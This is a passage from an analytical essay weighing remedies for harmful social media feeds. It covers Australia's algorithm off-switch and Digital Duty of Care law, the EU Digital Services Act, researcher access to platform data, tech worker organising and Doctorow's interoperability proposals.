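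Doctorow answers doubts about whether the pattern is general by arguing that the same laws and the same wave of mergers affected every large company, so we should expect them to get worse together. This is plausible, but famous cases of decline cannot confirm it, because they were chosen for having declined. A better test would compare similar services under stronger and weaker restraints. It would also need a measure of quality other than how much people use them, since the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues raised use without raising life satisfaction.

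## Which remedies does Guillaud back, and would they work?

Guillaud's most detailed discussion of how to reform social media feeds is *L'interrupteur algorithmique, une fausse bonne idée ?* ("The algorithm switch, a bad idea that looks good?"), an article of 14 October (Guillaud, 2026). It examines Australia's plan to use legislation to let people turn off algorithmic recommendations. Most of the reasoning comes from three Australian researchers, Daniel Angus, Jean Burgess and Amanda Third, whose opinion piece for *Tech Policy Press* Guillaud translates at length.

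The government had announced the plan five weeks earlier in a press release, *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either one that includes personalised recommendations or one that shows the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from social media.

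### An off switch for the algorithm

Angus, Burgess and Third want users to have more control, but think an on/off switch for recommendations gives them little, because the platform still decides what each setting does. Guillaud describes the choice as one between "a problematic selection" and being submerged. Someone who follows 800 accounts that each post three times a day would face 2,400 posts daily. Recommendation systems exist partly to handle this volume.

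A chronological feed also follows rules about what to include and in what order. It favours whoever posts most, so an account that posts thirty times a day takes up thirty times as much of the feed as one that posts once. Guillaud's article describes the second Australian option as chronological, but the press release doesn't specify an order. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the option determines which accounts' posts appear, but not how they are ordered. A platform could therefore drop strangers' posts and still rank the rest by engagement, which strengthens the researchers' case.

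Their argument about new users is weaker against this plan. They say that removing personalisation will not solve the problem if new users see misogynistic or violent posts before the system has any data on those users. That is a good objection to a feed of generally popular posts, but in a feed of followed accounts, a newcomer who follows nobody would see an empty page. The platform would have to suggest accounts, which could bring the harm back, but a regulator could check a list of suggested accounts more easily than a stream of videos.

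The researchers also see a tension in presenting "the algorithm" as a threat while asking platforms to detect more harm. Platforms need algorithms to find spam, coordinated abuse or repeated exposure to eating-disorder videos at this scale. The two demands conflict if "the algorithm" means every algorithm, but a government can consistently want less personalised recommendation and better moderation, provided the switch leaves the safety systems running.

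The feed experiments described earlier suggest that an off switch would do some good. On Facebook and Instagram, a chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent. Hawkins, a bakery owner and parliamentary candidate in Tasmania, makes this point in support of the reform. But neither that experiment nor the one on X found that switching off the algorithm changed political attitudes, so a switch would do more for someone who wants to spend less time on an app than for a country worried about polarisation.

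How many people would opt out of recommendations depends heavily on how platforms offer the choice. The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* notes that many jurisdictions let users opt out, but almost none make platforms keep asking whether they want to. A prompt reaches people who would never search through three levels of settings to find the option.

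### Which of these arguments does Guillaud adopt?

Guillaud's title for the October article ends in a question mark. The linking sentences are also outside quotation marks. One suggests that easier control over ranking criteria and the selection of sources is "perhaps more essential" than a binary choice. Guillaud finds it "encouraging" that the bill begins to address researchers' lack of access. Both remarks could still summarize what the three researchers wrote.

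The best sign of Guillaud's own opinion is in the passage on observability, the ability of independent researchers to examine what a platform's systems show to different users. Guillaud sets the term in bold and says observability is missing "once again", which seems to repeat an earlier complaint. It is reasonable to say that Guillaud backs observability, leans towards finer user controls and doubts the switch, though the first claim is the most certain and the last the least.

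The article also fits awkwardly with Guillaud's earlier views. The three researchers accept recommendation in principle but object to companies optimising it for advertising income and viewing time, which they say need not come first. Yet a feed optimised for a better goal still relies on a refined formula, like the school admissions systems that Guillaud criticised in 2021. He does not explain why refinement should work better for feeds. One possible reason is that a school place must go to somebody on some basis, whereas a feed can offer several rankings at once.

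### Changing what the system optimises

Users can change the objective for their own feeds, for example by asking for more local news and fewer posts from strangers. Or the company can change it for everyone, for example by giving less weight to replies and more to whether people later say a post was worth their time.

The researchers' own evidence counts against relying on a panel of sliders. They cite work on advertising transparency which found that information and control tools do not necessarily give users real control of a platform. They use this finding to argue against the off switch, but it applies at least as much to sliders, which take more effort to understand. Changing the default reaches people who never open the settings. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved hostile posts down the feed on X, suggests that such a change can reduce anger without greatly reducing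 visits.

But a company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to make the change voluntarily. If Guillaud's economic premise is right, somebody has to make the old objective more expensive to pursue.

### A digital duty of care

A digital duty of care legally requires platforms to identify foreseeable harms from their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If a service repeatedly steers a teenager towards videos that encourage eating disorders, an operator that relies on complaints removes each video somebody reports, but the recommendation system goes on finding similar ones. A duty of care requires the operator to look for the pattern, change the ranking or design that produces it, and check whether the change worked.

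This was still a bill when Guillaud wrote. Six weeks later, on 25 November, it passed the House of Representatives by 97 votes to 43, having passed the Senate by 36 to 23 after a deal with the Greens (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*, Associated Press). The communications minister, Anika Wells, announced a 12-month transition. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election.

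*Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that platforms will have to let users turn off algorithms. The government intends this, but the law provides for it only indirectly. The law firm Mallesons noticed in September that the draft did not directly address this choice. According to GeekRadar, Parliament has now given the minister powers to decide which services must offer it and how the controls work, and the government has been consulting on the rules. Angus, Burgess and Third had welcomed this flexibility, because YouTube's recommendations work differently from TikTok's. The details they worried about are therefore still undecided.

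The penalties grew during the negotiations. The maximum is now A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is the limit for a company with a turnover of A$1 billion, but the limit rises to A$200 million at a turnover of A$4 billion and to billions for the largest companies. In his 2021 column *Tech Monopolies and the Insufficient Necessity of Interoperability*, Doctorow writes that a fine smaller than the profit from the offence is "just a price". A share of turnover avoids that problem better than a fixed sum, if courts are willing to impose large penalties.

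The deal with the Greens also added a private right to sue, so people can seek damages without waiting for the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University whom So quotes, thinks this holds companies accountable more directly than fines do. The right to sue will probably work best for well-documented individual injuries. A user would find it much harder to prove that a ranking system caused their depression, which might have had other causes, especially when the company holds the records.

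Critics object most strongly on free speech grounds. A company that faces a huge fine for leaving something up, but no penalty for taking it down, will tend to remove too much. Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship", and the American ambassador complained of "vaguely defined" harms. The government made some concessions. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), an explainer from the Australia Institute, a think tank, says that the minister lost a proposed power to add new harms by regulation. The bill also gained a list of material that platforms need not suppress, including journalism, academic research and public health information. But its definition of what is harmful to children still ends with a catch-all for anything else that may seriously harm them, so the objection partly holds.

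Britain has already tried something similar, with disappointing early results. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the uncorrected transcript of a House of Lords hearing on 3 November, the chair cites a report by Ofcom, the British regulator. It found that children were still coming across harmful material about as often as before, although the duties to protect them had applied for nine months. Nine months is a short time to redesign a service, and exposure might have risen without the law. Still, the result is a reason to be less confident that a duty of care will work by itself.

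### Who can check?

Angus, Burgess and Third argue that without observability, companies would be the only judges of whether their own systems are safe. A company's own summary is not enough to judge safety. In an invented example, a platform truthfully reports that 0.5% of the videos it shows to teenagers promote extreme dieting. If exposure is even, each teenager sees one such video in 200, which may do little harm. But if 1% of teenagers receive all of them, and everyone watches the same number of videos, half of what those teenagers see promotes extreme dieting. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers need to know what different people see to tell which case is true.

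Weatherall, Angus and Carah propose that researchers be able to export platform data without limits on what they publish, and that Australians have stronger rights to download their own data and donate it. The Living Library's *Digital Duty of Care* summarises a brief by two Australian research centres, which offers two models for such a duty. One would make platforms assess and reduce risks, and the other would make them provide a healthy and rights-respecting environment. The second is more ambitious, but it would be harder to check whether platforms comply, because people disagree about what such an environment looks like.

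The Australian bill went part of the way. Its main provisions included data access for approved researchers, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) has a section on research that covers "sock puppet identities" as well as data access schemes. Sock puppets are fake accounts. An investigator can present one as a 17-year-old interested in fitness, for instance, and record what the platform recommends over the following week. This method requires no private data from real teenagers, but it doesn't capture how they behave.

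Privacy is the main difficulty with the other methods, since a viewing history can reveal someone's health, religion or sexuality. Requiring approval and secure conditions for access reduces this risk but excludes journalists and smaller groups. Guillaud's remark that town halls keep buying cameras despite unfavourable official reports is also a good reason to doubt that evidence alone will change what a company does. The evidence has to lead to consequences, which is why the researchers want observability alongside a duty of care.

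### What European law already provides

The EU's Digital Services Act, already in force, contains versions of all three proposals. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommendation systems and any options users have for changing them. It does not require platforms to offer such options, so users may still have no control over the ranking.

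Article 38 goes further, requiring services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling (the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests). A platform can comply by showing whatever is popular in the user's country instead of a chronological feed, and the researchers' objection about new users fully applies to that version.

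Preserving a user's choice of feed matters as much as offering the choice. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled one. The Australian plan addresses the same problem by making the user's choice the default, so that someone who chooses the following feed keeps it.

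Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, including those to elections, public debate and children. It also covers access to public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, its first fine under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its personalised recommendations, broke the law.

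The EU therefore has the legal tools called for in Guillaud's article, and has begun to use them, more than three years after adopting the Act in 2022. Its definition of risk is also closer to Guillaud's concerns than the Australian government's list of harms, which mostly covers content such as pornography, bullying and the promotion of eating disorders. A ranking system that gradually shifts people's politics, as X's did in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, would be hard to fit under anything on that list.

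### Workers who refuse

Regulators act from outside the company, but its employees set the recommendation algorithm's weights. In the extracts from *Against Tech Oligarchy* that Guillaud presented in November 2026, JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine emphasise that technology workers demanded a say over how companies design and deploy technology, whereas most unions concentrate on pay and hours. From 2017, these workers also protested against military contracts, called for carbon neutrality and supported Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse staff.

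For a feed, this would let engineers refuse to release a change that internal tests had shown to harm teenagers. A manager can replace one engineer who objects, but would struggle to replace the whole ranking team. Employees also know things that a regulator may take years to discover.

Guillaud is fairly clearly sympathetic to the movement, since he put the passage about design in bold and his October editorial interprets AI in terms of class. That doesn't amount to a claim that unions would fix recommendation systems, and the book's main examples are about other matters.

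The strongest objection is that mass layoffs broke much of this power after 2022, as the extracts recount. Tan and Redwine respond by discussing how to relaunch the movement. Even if the relaunch succeeded, people who distrust an owner's control over public debate would have some reason to distrust a workforce's as well. Twitter's employees, whom nobody had elected, helped to remove a president from the platform. Workers could avoid much of this problem by demanding published tests and protection for whistleblowers, and leaving decisions about particular speakers to others.

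Guillaud is a critic of capitalism, but in 2021 he had little faith in public ownership and leaned towards bans. He was thinking more about welfare, schools and surveillance than about feeds. For social media, the equivalent might be a ban on endless scrolling or on profiling minors. Companies would look for substitutes, and some users would lose features they like. But a ban on endless scrolling would be easier to check than a duty of care, because an inspector could open the app and see whether the feed ends.

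### Making it easier to leave

Doctorow prefers remedies that would let users leave a platform more easily, such as interoperability, which lets competing services exchange messages and data. A user could then leave one service and stay in touch with people still on it. Doctorow compares this with changing phone companies, where you keep your number and your friends need not even know that you have switched. This would remove much of the difficulty of switching that keeps people on Facebook.

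Suppose a user would get 20 euros' worth of enjoyment a year from a rival's better feed, and values contact with each of 100 Facebook friends at 1 euro. By leaving, the user would gain 20 euros of value but lose 100, so the user stays. If the two services exchange messages and 90% get through, the loss falls to about 10 euros and the user leaves. But if Facebook lets the connection deteriorate until only 70% get through, the loss rises to 30 euros and the user stays. Facebook can therefore defeat the law by making the connection unreliable, without cutting it.

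Doctorow expects this kind of sabotage. In 2012, voters in Massachusetts made car manufacturers share diagnostic data from cars' wired networks with independent mechanics. The manufacturers moved the data to wireless networks, which the law exempted, and voters took eight years to close the gap. Doctorow therefore wants to legalise what he calls competitive compatibility, in which a rival connects to a service without permission. For example, a rival's software could collect a user's Facebook posts and send back the replies. If Facebook broke the official connection, it would face a messy fight with unofficial ones.

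Doctorow would use antitrust law to put pressure on the companies, blocking mergers unless they could show that the deal would not harm competition. Since most antitrust cases end in settlements, a government could also make interoperability a condition of settling. The EU has since legislated for interoperability directly. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with rivals that ask, but this requirement does not extend to social networks.

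A social network is harder to open up than a phone line. If Ana moves to a new service and still receives Ben's posts, a company that Ben never chose now holds them. Someone banned from one service for harassment could continue from another, and the two operators may disagree about what counts as harassment. Doctorow acknowledges that privacy, spam and harassment would need careful planning, but he does not work out a plan in the column. Letting each service block accounts or whole services that break its rules would help, although a dominant company could use the same power to shut out competitors and claim it was for safety.

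Guillaud gives no clear sign of adopting this programme, and his earlier dismissal of hopes for an alternative digital world suggests he does not. The history he took from Tim Wu gives a more specific reason to doubt that it would work, because a rival funded by advertising would have the same motive to hold people's attention, and more competition might make it pursue that attention more aggressively. Doctorow could answer that he values competition only because it lets people decide how to live, and that users who can leave easily could choose a service that does not depend on advertising. That service would still need another way to pay for its servers and moderators, which interoperability does not provide.
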